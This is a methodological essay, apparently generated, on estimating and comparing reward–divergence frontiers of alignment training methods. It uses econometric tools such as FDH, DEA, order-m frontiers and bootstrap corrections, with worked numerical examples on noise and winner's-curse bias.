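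This version of DEA has variable returns to scale, so the output gained from each additional unit of input can change along the curve. Dropping the condition Σ wᵢ = 1 gives constant returns to scale, under which a firm can always double its output by doubling its inputs. Constant returns would be a poor assumption for alignment, because the best possible frontier flattens as divergence grows.

The invented example below has the reference policy at (0, 0) and three runs each of methods A and B. All the measurements are exact.

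| Run | KL | Gain | FDH frontier | FDH inefficiency | DEA frontier | DEA inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 nats | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 3 nats | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| A | 5 nats | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| B | 6 nats | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| B | 9 nats | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| A | 10 nats | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

FDH compares method B's run at 6 nats with A's run at 5 nats, which gained 0.1 more. DEA compares B's run with a weighted average of three quarters of A's run at 5 nats and one quarter of B's run at 9. The average divergence is 6 nats and the average gain is 2.05, so the inefficiency is 0.25.

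Under FDH, both methods have an average inefficiency of 0.033. Under DEA, A's average is still 0.033 but B's is 0.117. So even without noise, A looks better than B only if weighted averages are feasible.

A run can have an inefficiency score of zero without being good. Under FDH, B's run at 3 nats scores zero because the only other points at or below that divergence are the reference policy and A's run at 2 nats. *Data envelopment analysis with common-denominator ratio variables* (2026) warns that DEA often rates units as efficient when they are far from the true frontier, and that small samples make it prone to overfitting. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' best PPO and GRPO runs fell well short of the theoretical ceiling, but they would still lie on an envelope drawn around the runs in that study.

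### Are averages of policies feasible?

With bakeries, it may be unclear whether an average of two production plans would work in practice. With policies, there is a simple way to achieve it. Before each response, a weighted coin decides which of two models will answer. If model 1 answers with probability w, the result is a mixed policy:

πₘ = wπ₁ + (1 − w)π₂

Its average reward is exactly the weighted average of the two models' rewards. Its divergence is:

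KL(πₘ ‖ π₀) = w·KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + (1 − w)·KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) − S

where S = w·KL(π₁ ‖ πₘ) + (1 − w)·KL(π₂ ‖ πₘ). Since S cannot be negative, the mixture's divergence is never above the weighted average. This is a standard property of KL divergence, known as convexity. It means that the set of points reachable by *any* policy is convex, so a straight line between two reachable points never leaves the set. DEA's central assumption therefore holds for the best frontier over all policies, and the weights wᵢ can be read as the probabilities of using each model.

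Mixing can do slightly better than the DEA line. S is largest when the two models never write the same responses, and it then equals the entropy of the coin, which is 0.69 nats for a fair coin and 0.56 nats for odds of three to one. Mixing A's run at 5 nats with B's run at 9, at odds of three to one in favor of A, would therefore give a gain of 2.05 at a divergence between 5.44 and 6 nats.

The set of reward–divergence points that one training method can reach need not be convex. A mixture of two DPO models is a valid policy, but DPO training may have no setting that produces it, and using the mixture means keeping both models. Averaging the two models' weights is a different operation, and the resulting model won't necessarily have the average of their rewards or divergences. A method could also train well with a weak or strong penalty but badly with one in between.

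A straight line between Method B's runs at 3 and 9 nats passes through a gain of 1.85 at 6 nats, but B's actual run at 6 nats gained 1.8. A DEA frontier drawn from B's runs alone would give that middle run an inefficiency of 0.05, while an FDH frontier would give it zero. The run may have been a poor one, or B's true frontier may curve inward at that point. One run at 6 nats isn't enough to tell which.

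Economists also disagree about whether to assume convexity. Simar and Wilson (2026), in *Nonparametric Models of Production*, cite several empirical studies in which the data did not support the assumption, and they recommend testing it. If it is false, DEA converges on the wrong frontier as the sample grows.

If the assumption is true, however, it makes the estimate more precise. With one input, one output and no noise, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for FDH and n^(−2/3) for DEA, where n is the number of observations. Eight times as many runs would therefore cut FDH's error by a factor of 2.8 and DEA's by a factor of 4.

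Simar and Wilson also describe linearised FDH, a compromise that joins the corners of the staircase with straight lines but does not force the curve to be concave. In simulations it had less bias and variance than ordinary FDH. In the six-run example, it would raise the inefficiency of B's 6-nat run from 0.1 to 0.25, as DEA does, but leave that of B's 3-nat run at zero.

DEA is therefore the natural choice for estimating what any policy could achieve, or what a developer could achieve by mixing trained models. FDH is safer for a developer who must release a single model trained by one method.

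### Why subtract instead of dividing?

Economists usually report efficiency as a ratio, such as 120 loaves out of a possible 150. This makes sense because zero loaves really means no bread. Reward has no natural zero, because only differences in reward are meaningful. In the example, A's run at 10 nats gained 2.4 and the frontier there is 2.5. The ratio of the raw rewards depends on the score the reward model happens to give the reference policy:

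| Reference policy's average reward | Run's reward | Frontier's reward | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 93% | 0.1 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 96% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 99% | 0.1 |

When gains are measured from the reference policy, the ratio of a run's gain to the frontier's gain doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of reward. This ratio can be a useful summary, but it exaggerates small shortfalls near the reference policy, where all gains are small. Relative to the DEA frontier, B's run at 3 nats scores 92% and A's run at 10 nats scores 96%, although both fall short by 0.1 units of reward. A run that ends with less reward than the reference policy would have a negative score.

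*Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano, 2022) introduces a software package for DEA and notes that some DEA models cannot handle zero or negative data. It recommends shifting such data until all values are positive, but cautions that this is not always appropriate. Shifting would not be appropriate for a ratio of rewards, because the size of the shift would determine the score.

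Economists also have an additive measure, the directional distance, which avoids the problem. One picks a direction and asks how far a point can move that way before it leaves the production set. Moving straight up gives:

inefficiency = largest d for which (KL, gain + d) is feasible

This is the inefficiency score used in the six-run example. Simar and Wilson (2013), in *Statistical Approaches for Nonparametric Frontier Models*, point out that additive distances allow negative values, so they suit outputs such as the return on an investment fund. In alignment, additive distances are also unaffected by the choice of zero for the reward.

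Inefficiency scores still depend on the reward model's units. If a second reward model's rewards are twice as spread out, every inefficiency score doubles. The ranking of runs stays the same, but inefficiency scores from the two reward models are not directly comparable. One remedy is to divide each inefficiency score by the standard deviation of the reference policy's rewards under the same reward model.

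KL divergence has a natural zero and a fixed unit, so ratios along the horizontal axis are meaningful. The DEA frontier reaches a gain of 1.8 at 4.67 nats, so B's run at 6 nats could have achieved the same gain with 78% of its divergence. This figure would not change if the reward model added a constant to every score, because the run and the frontier would move up together. However, it measures how much divergence the run wasted, while the vertical score measures how much reward it lost.

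Ratios can also work well when both quantities have a natural zero. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applied Farrell's theory to language models by dividing the cost of one attempt at a problem by the probability of a correct answer. If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 8 cents on average. Reward per nat has no comparable meaning, because nobody can add up several low-divergence models to get one with a high reward. It would also favour models that had barely moved from the reference model. In the example, A's run at 2 nats would come first with 0.5 per nat, while B's run at 9 nats, which had the highest gain, would score 0.28 and beat only A's run at 10 nats.

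### Earlier uses of DEA on AI models

Several researchers have applied DEA to language models, with resources or prices as inputs instead of KL divergence. The earliest of these studies is *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022). Its inputs were training time and the logarithm of the number of trainable parameters, and its outputs were speed and average score on GLUE, a set of nine English language tasks. The models are old and small, so the study is now useful mainly as an example of the method.

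The comparison covered 14 models, five of them at three learning rates each, giving 24 configurations. Under variable returns, four configurations were efficient. These included RoBERTa-base, which scored 0.830 on GLUE, and a much smaller, simple classifier, which scored only 0.408. DEA can rate both as efficient because it accounts for how few resources the classifier used. RoBERTa-base had an efficiency of 1.00 at its best learning rate and 0.65 at its worst, so a poor learning rate could make a good model look inefficient.

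The logarithm creates the same problem as an arbitrary zero in reward. Counting parameters in thousands rather than ones would subtract a constant from every logarithm, which could change the ratio scores. Zhou and colleagues mention stochastic DEA, which allows for noise, but did not use it, and their results do not include variation across seeds.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, used DEA to compare the prices of 318 language models with their quality scores. The main analysis assumed constant returns to scale, so with one input and one output, a model's efficiency is its quality per dollar divided by the best quality per dollar in the sample. Only two models were on the frontier, both priced at $0.01 per million tokens, and the average efficiency was 0.087. Input prices ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, while quality ranged from 0 to 100, so differences in price largely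 determined the efficiency scores.

As a check, Du changed the quality scores by 20% in either direction, and the ranking of models stayed the same. This is weak evidence about noise, because the ranking could not have changed if all the scores moved by the same percentage, and if they moved separately, the result would mainly reflect the enormous range of prices. Switching to variable returns made more difference, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77. Du also used a bootstrap to estimate uncertainty in the rate of price decline, but did not report one for the efficiency scores.

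Of these studies, *CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reward–divergence plot. It tests a system that helps language models solve programming-contest problems, plots the share of problems solved against cost, and draws a variable-returns DEA frontier for each of three underlying models. The system was on the frontier for all three.

Under variable returns, the system that solves the most problems is on the frontier whatever it costs, unless another system solves as many at a lower price. CP-Agent solved the most in all three cases. Its percentages on the 167 test problems correspond to 17 solved with GPT-4o, against 16 for its closest rival, 78 against 76 with a Qwen model, and 81 against 67 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat. Wang and colleagues give confidence intervals for CP-Agent's improvement over DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat used alone, but their efficiency analysis treats every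 score as exact. With GPT-4o, CP-Agent could have fallen off the frontier if its rival had solved two more problems.

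## How does noise bias a frontier drawn through the best runs?

FDH and DEA draw the frontier through the best observed runs and treat every measurement as exact. Noise makes this frontier too high, because the run with the highest measured reward usually has a measurement error in its favor. Sampling only a few runs has the opposite effect, because the best of them usually falls short of the best run possible.

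Statisticians call the upward error the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, describes how, among models with the same true performance, scores near the top of a ranking tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low.

### How large are the two errors?

Suppose all of a method's runs end at 5 nats, and each run's true reward falls short of the frontier by an amount equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Without noise, the best of n runs is on average 0.5/(n + 1) below the frontier. Now suppose each measured reward also has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the calculated average error in the frontier's height:

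| Runs | Without noise | With noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 too low | 0.07 too low |
| 8 | 0.06 too low | about right |
| 20 | 0.02 too low | 0.06 too high |
| 100 | less than 0.01 too low | 0.15 too high |

The errors happen to cancel at about eight runs. Adding more runs makes the frontier less accurate, because a lucky measurement becomes more likely.

Real runs are spread along the divergence axis, so the downward error shrinks more slowly than in this example. With FDH, halving the error usually takes four times as many runs. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010) show in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* that it can take eight times as many if runs become steadily rarer towards the frontier. They also describe FDH as "very non-robust to extremes".

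### Unequal sweeps

The upward error matters most when one method has had more runs than another. Among n equally good runs with normal noise, the highest measurement exceeds the true reward by an average of 1.03 standard deviations for n = 4 and 1.87 for n = 20. Suppose two identical methods have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and near some divergence budget method A has four runs and method B has 20. On average, A's frontier will be 0.103 too high there and B's 0.187 too high, so B appears to lead by 0.084. B will also have the highest of the 24 measurements 83% of the time, because it has 20 of the 24 runs.

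Unequal sweeps occur in practice, often for good reasons. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which proposes a different reference model for DPO, first tried seven values of β for ordinary DPO. For SimPO, which also has a margin setting, γ, it first tried 12 combinations of β and γ. If all these settings were equally good, noise alone would put SimPO's best result ahead by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

If each method has the same number of runs near each budget and both are equally noisy, their upward errors are equal and cancel in the comparison. But if B's noise is 0.1 and A's is 0.05, taking the best of 20 runs for each still gives B an undeserved lead of 0.09.

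A comparison can also be unfair when every method gets the same number of runs, if the settings suit one method better. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) ran a dense grid of DPO settings on models of several sizes. Performance depended strongly on the learning rate and β, and Mahadik concludes that developers need to tune them for each model, dataset and evaluation objective. A grid borrowed from another study might cover one method's best region and miss another's. Experimenters should therefore choose the number of runs and the search ranges before seeing any results.

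Researchers should also report how many configurations they tried. An appendix to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares 12 combinations of learning rate and training length, all with one seed. It warns that its confidence intervals do not adjust for choosing among configurations, and it uses the comparison to show how sensitive the results are to the settings, rather than to select the best configuration.

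### Many checkpoints from one run

Plotting every checkpoint creates a similar imbalance. Suppose the noise of 0.1 combines seed noise of 0.08 with evaluation noise of 0.06, since 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.1². Methods A and B each have four runs, but A has one checkpoint per run near the budget and B has five. If B's true reward barely changes between those checkpoints and each checkpoint has its own evaluation error, B's highest point will be about 0.16 too high on average, compared with 0.10 for A.

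Twenty separate runs would raise the error to 0.19. Checkpoints from the same run add less error because they share the random effect of its seed. They would add even less if the experimenter scored them all on the same prompts, because their evaluation errors would be similar.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing one checkpoint from each run using a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the last checkpoint before divergence exceeds the budget. The rule must not depend on the measured reward.

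### A front that disappeared on re-measurement

A laser experiment shows how misleading a front of lucky points can be. Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011), in *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, searched for laser pulses that would produce many ions from nitromethane at low pulse intensity. Their algorithm adjusted 80 pulse-shaper settings, kept the combinations with the best measurements and generated new candidates from them, without ever remeasuring the combinations it kept.

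The resulting front was better than a reference curve for unshaped pulses. But when Shir and colleagues measured the saved settings repeatedly, the averages formed a "dramatically worse" front, which was neither better nor worse than the reference overall. They could not reproduce the most attractive point, which combined a high ion yield with a low intensity and seems to have been an outlier.

The outlier also did lasting damage to the search. Earlier experiments had repeatedly found good pulses in that region, but the outlier displaced the real solutions nearby. Noise thus made the front look too good and removed points that belonged on it.

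A second, more stable experiment re-measured the surviving settings every ten generations. This time the front held up when it was re-measured at the end. The area it enclosed was 24.5% larger than the area under the reference. But in one set of simulations, re-measuring in every generation gave worse results than never re-measuring.

Most alignment sweeps are much smaller and fix their settings in advance. The danger increases when researchers choose new settings close to the best results so far. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2021) shows how a search method that treats the observed front as the true one uses its budget "trying to optimize noise". The paper's alternative averages over many plausible versions of the true front, and in the paper's illustration it found good points along the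 whole curve instead of in a few clusters.

### What re-scoring can correct

Scoring the selected models again on fresh prompts corrects for evaluation noise but not for seed noise. With seed noise of 0.08 and evaluation noise of 0.06, the best of 20 equally good runs appears 0.19 above the average run. About 0.12 of this comes from the seed and 0.07 from the evaluation, so the fresh score will be 0.07 lower on average.

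A developer who releases that model keeps the remaining 0.12, but another run of the same configuration would not, on average, reproduce it. In the comparison of four runs with 20, re-scoring each method's best run reduces B's false lead from 0.08 to 0.05. Retraining the selected configurations with new seeds would remove the false lead. The laser experiment was closer to retraining than to re-scoring, because each new measurement involved producing the pulse again, and most of the noise came from errors in that step.

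Re-scoring works only if the new score replaces the old one, because averaging the two would keep half of the luck from the first evaluation. The experimenter also has to estimate divergence again, since a run may have reached the front because its KL estimate was too low. Re-scoring only the front can miss a good run that had an unlucky first score, so it is better to also include runs slightly below it. Choosing the best of the new scores brings back some of the upward error, which a third set of prompts could remove.

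When a new evaluation is too expensive, a shrinkage estimate can stand in for it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) multiplies the winner's measured lead over the average candidate by

h = s² / (s² + v)

where v is the variance due to evaluation noise and s² is the variance of the candidates' true scores, which one estimates by subtraction, as with seed noise. In the example above, h is 0.0064 / 0.01 = 0.64, so a measured lead of 0.19 becomes 0.12, the same as re-scoring would give on average.

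Neither correction helps if the scorer is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that when researchers choose a decision rule and then evaluate it with a statistical model, training that model on separate data does not rule out false gains. Similarly, if a fine-tuned model wins because the reward model overrates a certain style of answer, it will win again on fresh prompts.

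The gap between the original and new scores also matters to a user choosing a model. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) argues that evaluations of a search method should include the loss to a user who picks a worse solution because its quality was mispredicted. For a frontier plot, that loss is the true reward of the best model within the divergence budget minus the true reward of the model that looked best.

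### The expected best of m runs

Another approach is to estimate a less extreme frontier. Cazals, Florens and Simar (2000), in *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation*, introduced the order-m frontier, which economists call a partial frontier because some observations lie beyond it. For alignment, it is the average gain of the best of m runs drawn at random from those within a divergence budget x:

frontier of order m at x = E[ max(g₁, …, gₘ) ], for runs with KL ≤ x

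To estimate it, one takes the N observed runs within the budget, sorts their gains from lowest, g₍₁₎, to highest, g₍N₎, and calculates

Σᵢ g₍ᵢ₎ · [ (i/N)ᵐ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵐ ]

The term (i/N)ᵐ is the chance that m random draws all come from the lowest i runs, if the same run can be drawn more than once. The bracket is therefore the chance that run i is the best one drawn.

Suppose five runs within 5 nats have gains of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0. With m = 1, the estimate is their mean, 1.54. It rises to 1.68 for m = 2 and 1.77 for m = 3, and approaches the FDH value of 2.0 as m grows. If the top run had gained 1.7 instead of 2.0, FDH would fall by 0.3 but the order-2 frontier by only 0.11.

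Machine-learning researchers use the same calculation to report searches over training settings. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting the expected best validation score against m, the number of settings tried. Its estimator has the same weights as the order-m estimator, but a frontier plot fixes m and varies the divergence budget.

Their results show why m matters. They tried 50 random settings each for a simple classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network on rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score in searches of fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did in longer searches.

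### Correcting the estimator and choosing m

The formula above gives values that are slightly too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove this and give an unbiased alternative that draws m different runs:

Σᵢ g₍ᵢ₎ · C(i − 1, m − 1) / C(N, m)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The weight is the chance that run i is the best in a random set of m different runs. For the five runs above, the order-2 estimate rises from 1.68 to 1.72. In one simulation by Tang and colleagues with 25 trials per model, the original formula on average ranked the wrong model higher for searches of 20 to 25 trials.

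The correction matters when methods have different numbers of runs. With m = 4 and noise of 0.1, the original formula would place method A (four runs) 0.076 above its true average and method B (20 runs) 0.097 above, so B would keep a false lead of 0.02. The unbiased formula places both 0.103 above on average, which removes the lead. A's estimate is still very uncertain, because with four runs and m = 4 it is just A's highest measurement.

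The order-m frontier makes the upward error equal for two equally noisy methods but does not remove it. If a developer plans to train m models and release the best one, the frontier should include the part of this error that comes from seed luck, because the developer will benefit from it. Re-scoring or using more prompts can reduce the part that comes from evaluation luck, which does not benefit the developer.

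This suggests setting m to the number of runs a developer would realistically train within a given budget. It cannot exceed the number of runs the smaller sweep has within that budget, and should preferably be much lower. Tang and colleagues found that, with 50 trials, resampled 95% intervals contained the true expected best of 20 only about 70% of the time. Cazals and colleagues used m = 30 to study the costs of about 10,000 French post offices, which left 27% of them beyond the frontier. Few alignment sweeps have enough runs for such a large m.

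A partial frontier has drawbacks. It does not show the highest reward a method can reach, and runs above it have negative inefficiency scores. It can also fall as the budget rises, although a larger budget cannot make the best available model worse. If a sixth run with a gain of 1.0 came within the budget in the example above, the original order-2 estimate would drop from 1.68 to 1.63. Simar and Wilson note an easy way to force the estimated frontier to rise with the budget without changing its large-sample properties.

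A bigger problem for alignment is that the result depends on where the runs lie along the divergence axis. If 15 of a method's 20 runs within 10 nats ended near 2 nats, four random draws would all come from those 15 runs 32% of the time. The method would then look poor at 10 nats because of the settings the experimenter chose. Both sweeps should therefore have a similar spread of divergence, or the calculation should include only runs close to the budget.

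### Quantile frontiers

A quantile frontier, also called an order-α frontier, does not depend on how large the highest reward gains are. At each budget, it is the gain that a fraction α of the runs within that budget do not exceed. With 20 runs and α = 0.84, it passes through the fourth-highest gain, so raising the three highest would not change it.

Daouia and Gijbels, in *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling*, connect the two partial frontiers. The order-m frontier is the mean of the best of m runs. The quantile frontier with

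α = (1/2)^(1/m)

is the median of the same quantity. For m = 4, this gives α = 0.84.

They also prove that a single sufficiently extreme observation can move an order-m frontier by any amount, whatever the value of m. With 20 runs and α = 0.84, it would take four such observations to do the same to the quantile frontier. The quantile frontier is therefore more resistant to gross errors, such as a fault in the scoring code, but it is usually less precise than the order-m frontier when the data contain no such errors.

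The protection also disappears in small samples. With 20 runs, the quantile frontier that corresponds to m is identical to FDH once m reaches 14. With four runs, this happens at m = 3. In both cases, the order-m frontier stays below FDH under the original formula. Daouia and Gijbels therefore recommend calculating both frontiers and checking whether they lead to similar conclusions.

Neither FDH nor a quantile frontier is suitable for estimating how much reward an extra nat of divergence adds. *Partial frontiers are not quantiles* (2022) points out that both are step functions, so they cannot provide shadow prices, which is the economists' term for the value of one more unit of input. On a reward–divergence plot, the shadow price is the frontier's slope, which is zero along each step and undefined at each jump.

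## Can the bootstrap say how uncertain a frontier is?

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from a single data set. An experimenter with n observations draws n of them at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the result. Repeating this a thousand times gives a spread of results, which is used to estimate how much the result would vary across repeated experiments. This usually works well for averages, but a frontier through the best runs is harder because it depends on a few extreme points.

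### Prompts, seeds or configurations

Before using the bootstrap, an experimenter has to decide what to redraw. Redrawing prompts and responses shows how much the trained models' scores would change on another test set. Redrawing seeds shows how much the result would change if someone retrained every configuration. Redrawing configurations shows what another sweep might have found with settings drawn at random from the same ranges. Redrawing configurations suits a random search but not a fixed grid, because a repeat of the experiment would use the same grid. If the plot includes several checkpoints per run, the experimenter has to redraw each run's checkpoints together.

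In each repetition of a nested bootstrap, the experimenter resamples seeds within each configuration, then prompts, then responses to each prompt, all with replacement, and recomputes the frontier. If all models answered the same prompts, each repetition should use the same resampled prompts for every model, so that the prompts' shared difficulty still cancels in comparisons.

The choice of level matters even for a simple average. Take the earlier example of five seeds, each scored on its own 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across seeds and 1 across prompts. The correct standard error of the average reward is 0.038. The table shows the calculated standard error that each bootstrap would typically give:

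| Level redrawn | Question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | How would these five models score on other prompts? | 0.014 |
| Seeds only | How would five new runs score? | 0.034 |
| Seeds, then prompts | How would five new runs score? | 0.037 |

The nested version comes close here partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancel. It counts evaluation noise almost twice, because the five measured scores already contain that noise. It also understates the variance across seeds by a fifth, because five scores lie closer to their own average than to the true average.

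The bootstrap is unreliable with only five seeds. If rewards are normally distributed, the true standard deviation across seeds could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate from five runs. A bootstrap interval that takes the middle 95% of resampled averages would contain the true average only about 84% of the time with five seeds, and about 90% with ten. Also, if none of the original seeds includes a rare failure, no resample can include one either.

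### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails for an envelope

Suppose ten separate runs end near the same divergence, their measurements have no noise, and the best run gained 2.0 in reward. A bootstrap resample of ten runs omits the best run with probability (9/10)¹⁰, or 35%. The redrawn frontier is therefore 2.0 in the other 65% of resamples. It falls to the second-best run in 24% of resamples and to the third-best in 8%. It never rises above 2.0, although the true frontier is almost certainly higher.

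An interval covering the middle 95% of these redrawn heights therefore misses the true frontier. A more careful approach estimates the gap between the observed and true frontiers from the gap between the redrawn and observed ones. This is also unreliable, because the redrawn frontier exactly matches the observed one in 65% of resamples, while the observed frontier almost never exactly matches the true one.

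More runs do not help, because the probability that a resample repeats the maximum is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 63% as n grows. Wilson and Simar (1995) give this formula in *Bootstrap Estimation for Nonparametric Efficiency Estimates*, using the example of estimating the upper end of a range from the largest value in a sample. Statisticians had long known that the bootstrap fails on this problem.

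DEA has the same weakness, although it averages between runs. *Asymptotics and Consistent Bootstraps for DEA Estimators in Non-parametric Frontier Models* (Kneip, Simar and Wilson, 2006 discussion paper, published 2008) proves that the height of a DEA frontier at any one point depends almost entirely on observations in a small region around it. As the sample grows, that region shrinks so fast that the number of observations inside it stays roughly constant. Even with thousands of runs, the bootstrap would therefore be resampling only a handful of relevant runs at each point.

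### Smoothing the redrawn runs

One repair is to redraw from a smooth distribution instead of the observed points. Wilson and Simar's working paper sets out this smoothed bootstrap, which they published in 1998. Their version uses ratios of output to the frontier. With inefficiency scores in reward units, the equivalent steps are:

1. Draw the DEA frontier and calculate every run's inefficiency score.
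2. For each run, pick one of the scores at random and add a small normal error. If the result is negative, remove the minus sign, because no run can lie above the frontier. Rescale the new scores so that their variance matches the original.
3. Keep each run's divergence, and set its new gain to the DEA frontier at that divergence minus its new score.
4. Draw a DEA frontier around these artificial runs, and measure each original run's distance to it.
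5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more.

In the earlier example of six runs, method B's run at 6 nats gained 1.8, and the DEA frontier there was 2.05. Suppose step 2 picks a score of 0.1 and adds an error of −0.13. The result is −0.03, which becomes 0.03, so the artificial run gains 2.05 − 0.03 = 2.02 (ignoring the rescaling).

Each artificial frontier tends to lie a little below the DEA frontier, just as the DEA frontier lies below the true one. The average drop therefore estimates how far the DEA frontier is below the true one, and the spread of the drops gives a confidence interval. Wilson and Simar warn that correcting for the drop can increase the overall error. They consider this unlikely when the square of the estimated drop is much larger than its variance.

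They tried the method on 70 educational organisations with five inputs and three outputs. DEA rated 27 of them fully efficient. One of these had a corrected efficiency of about 93%, with a 90% interval from about 88% to 98%. Across all 70, the average correction was 4.6 percentage points. When they cut the bandwidth (the typical size of the error added in step 2) by more than a factor of three, the average correction fell by nearly a third, to 3.2 points. They describe the procedure as somewhat robust to this choice, but that change is not trivial. Alignment data, with one input and one output, should need smaller corrections for the same number of observations.

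The simple version also assumes that inefficiency has the same distribution everywhere along the frontier. A training method that becomes erratic at high divergence would violate this assumption, and step 2 could then give a low-divergence run a large shortfall that occurs only at high divergence. Simar and Wilson relaxed it in 2000.

The 1995 paper describes the procedure as consistent, meaning that the bootstrap distribution approaches the correct one as the sample grows. Kneip and colleagues later pointed out that nobody had proved this. Their smoothed version, which they proved consistent, also smooths the frontier, because DEA's error depends on how sharply the true frontier curves. A DEA frontier consists of straight segments, so artificial runs placed below it don't reproduce that curvature.

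To estimate the frontier's uncertainty at divergence x, their method replaces the DEA frontier F with

F*(z) = F(x) + b² · [ F(x + (z − x)/b) − F(x) ]

where z is any nearby divergence and b is between 0 and 1. With b = 0.5, the change in F* over 1 nat is a quarter of the change in F over 2 nats. This widens the range over which the straight segments average out, and the factor b² keeps the curvature the same.

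In simulations with one input, one output and 100 observations, 95% intervals from this method contained the true efficiency 93.4% of the time with b = 0.6, a value close to the rule of thumb. Leaving the frontier unsmoothed (b = 1) gave 92.7%. With 25 observations, the unsmoothed version did slightly better, at 91.3% against 88.3%. The simpler, unsmoothed method may therefore be good enough for sweeps of the size common in alignment research, even though it is not consistent.

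### Drawing fewer runs

The other repair keeps the original points but draws only m of the n runs, with m much smaller than n. If n is 100 and m is 40, a resample includes the best run only 33% of the time instead of 63%. As n grows, m has to grow too, but more slowly, so that this chance falls towards zero.

A frontier from m runs is less accurate than one from n, so the gaps must be scaled down. The scaling uses the convergence rates given earlier for one input and one output, which are n^(−1/2) for FDH and n^(−2/3) for DEA.

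For FDH to come within δ of the true frontier at some budget, at least one run must lie within the budget and no more than δ below the frontier's height there. On a rising frontier, such runs fall in a roughly triangular region with height δ and width proportional to δ. Its area is proportional to δ², so with n runs, one is likely to fall inside it once nδ² is around 1, which makes δ proportional to n^(−1/2).

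DEA can draw a straight line between runs on either side of the budget. If two points on a smooth curve are a distance h apart, the line between them falls below the curve by an amount proportional to h². The useful runs therefore lie in a strip of width h and depth h², whose area is proportional to h³. This makes h proportional to n^(−1/3), and the error, h², proportional to n^(−2/3).

With n = 100 and m = 40, one therefore multiplies the gaps between the redrawn and observed DEA frontiers by (40/100)^(2/3), or 0.54. With m = 10, the factor is 0.22.

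Kneip and colleagues proved that this method is consistent for DEA if m = n^κ, for any κ between 0 and 1. In practice the choice of κ matters a great deal. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true efficiency in their simulations with one input and one output. The last column is the ordinary bootstrap:

| Observations | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.8 | κ = 0.9 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
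| 25 | 97.6% | 96.7% | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 93.4% | 83.3% |
| 800 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 77.9% |

The ordinary bootstrap gets worse as the sample grows. A κ of 0.8 works well at all three sizes, but a researcher with real data can't check this, and the best value was lower with two inputs and two outputs. Kneip and colleagues advised against the method in 2006 for this reason. Simar and Wilson are more positive in their February 2026 survey because they have since developed a way to choose m from the data. They report that this choice works well in simulations for both FDH and DEA, even with moderate samples, and that the best m is often well below n/2.

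Instead of bootstrapping, one can use the envelope's limiting distribution, which is the distribution its errors approach in large samples. For FDH this is a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values. Gijbels, Mammen, Park and Simar derived the limiting distribution for DEA with one input and one output in 1999, so the proof by Kneip and colleagues was new only for problems with more inputs or outputs. But the limiting distribution depends on the frontier's curvature and on how densely runs cluster beneath it, and both are hard to estimate from a few dozen runs.

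Partial frontiers largely avoid these problems. They use the expected best of m runs, where m is the number of runs a developer would train, not the size of the resample. According to Simar and Wilson, when m is fixed, the estimate has normally distributed errors in large samples and the ordinary bootstrap is valid. This helps only if m is small compared with the number of runs in the sample, as Tang and colleagues' poor coverage for the best of 20 trials out of 50 suggests.

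### Averages of inefficiency scores

*When Bias Kills the Variance* (Kneip, Simar and Wilson, 2015) shows why the usual test can go wrong when comparing two training methods by their average inefficiency scores. Without noise, an envelope lies on or below the true frontier everywhere, so every estimated score is too low or exactly right. Averaging cannot cancel these errors because none of the scores is too high.

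Whether this matters depends on how quickly the bias shrinks compared with the standard error of the average, which is proportional to n^(−1/2). With one input and one output, FDH's bias shrinks at the same rate, so it remains a fixed multiple of the standard error. If the two are equal, a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean 83% of the time, however many runs there are.

DEA's bias is proportional to n^(−2/3), so with enough runs it becomes negligible and the ordinary central limit theorem applies. This can take many runs, because the ratio of bias to standard error is proportional to n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many.

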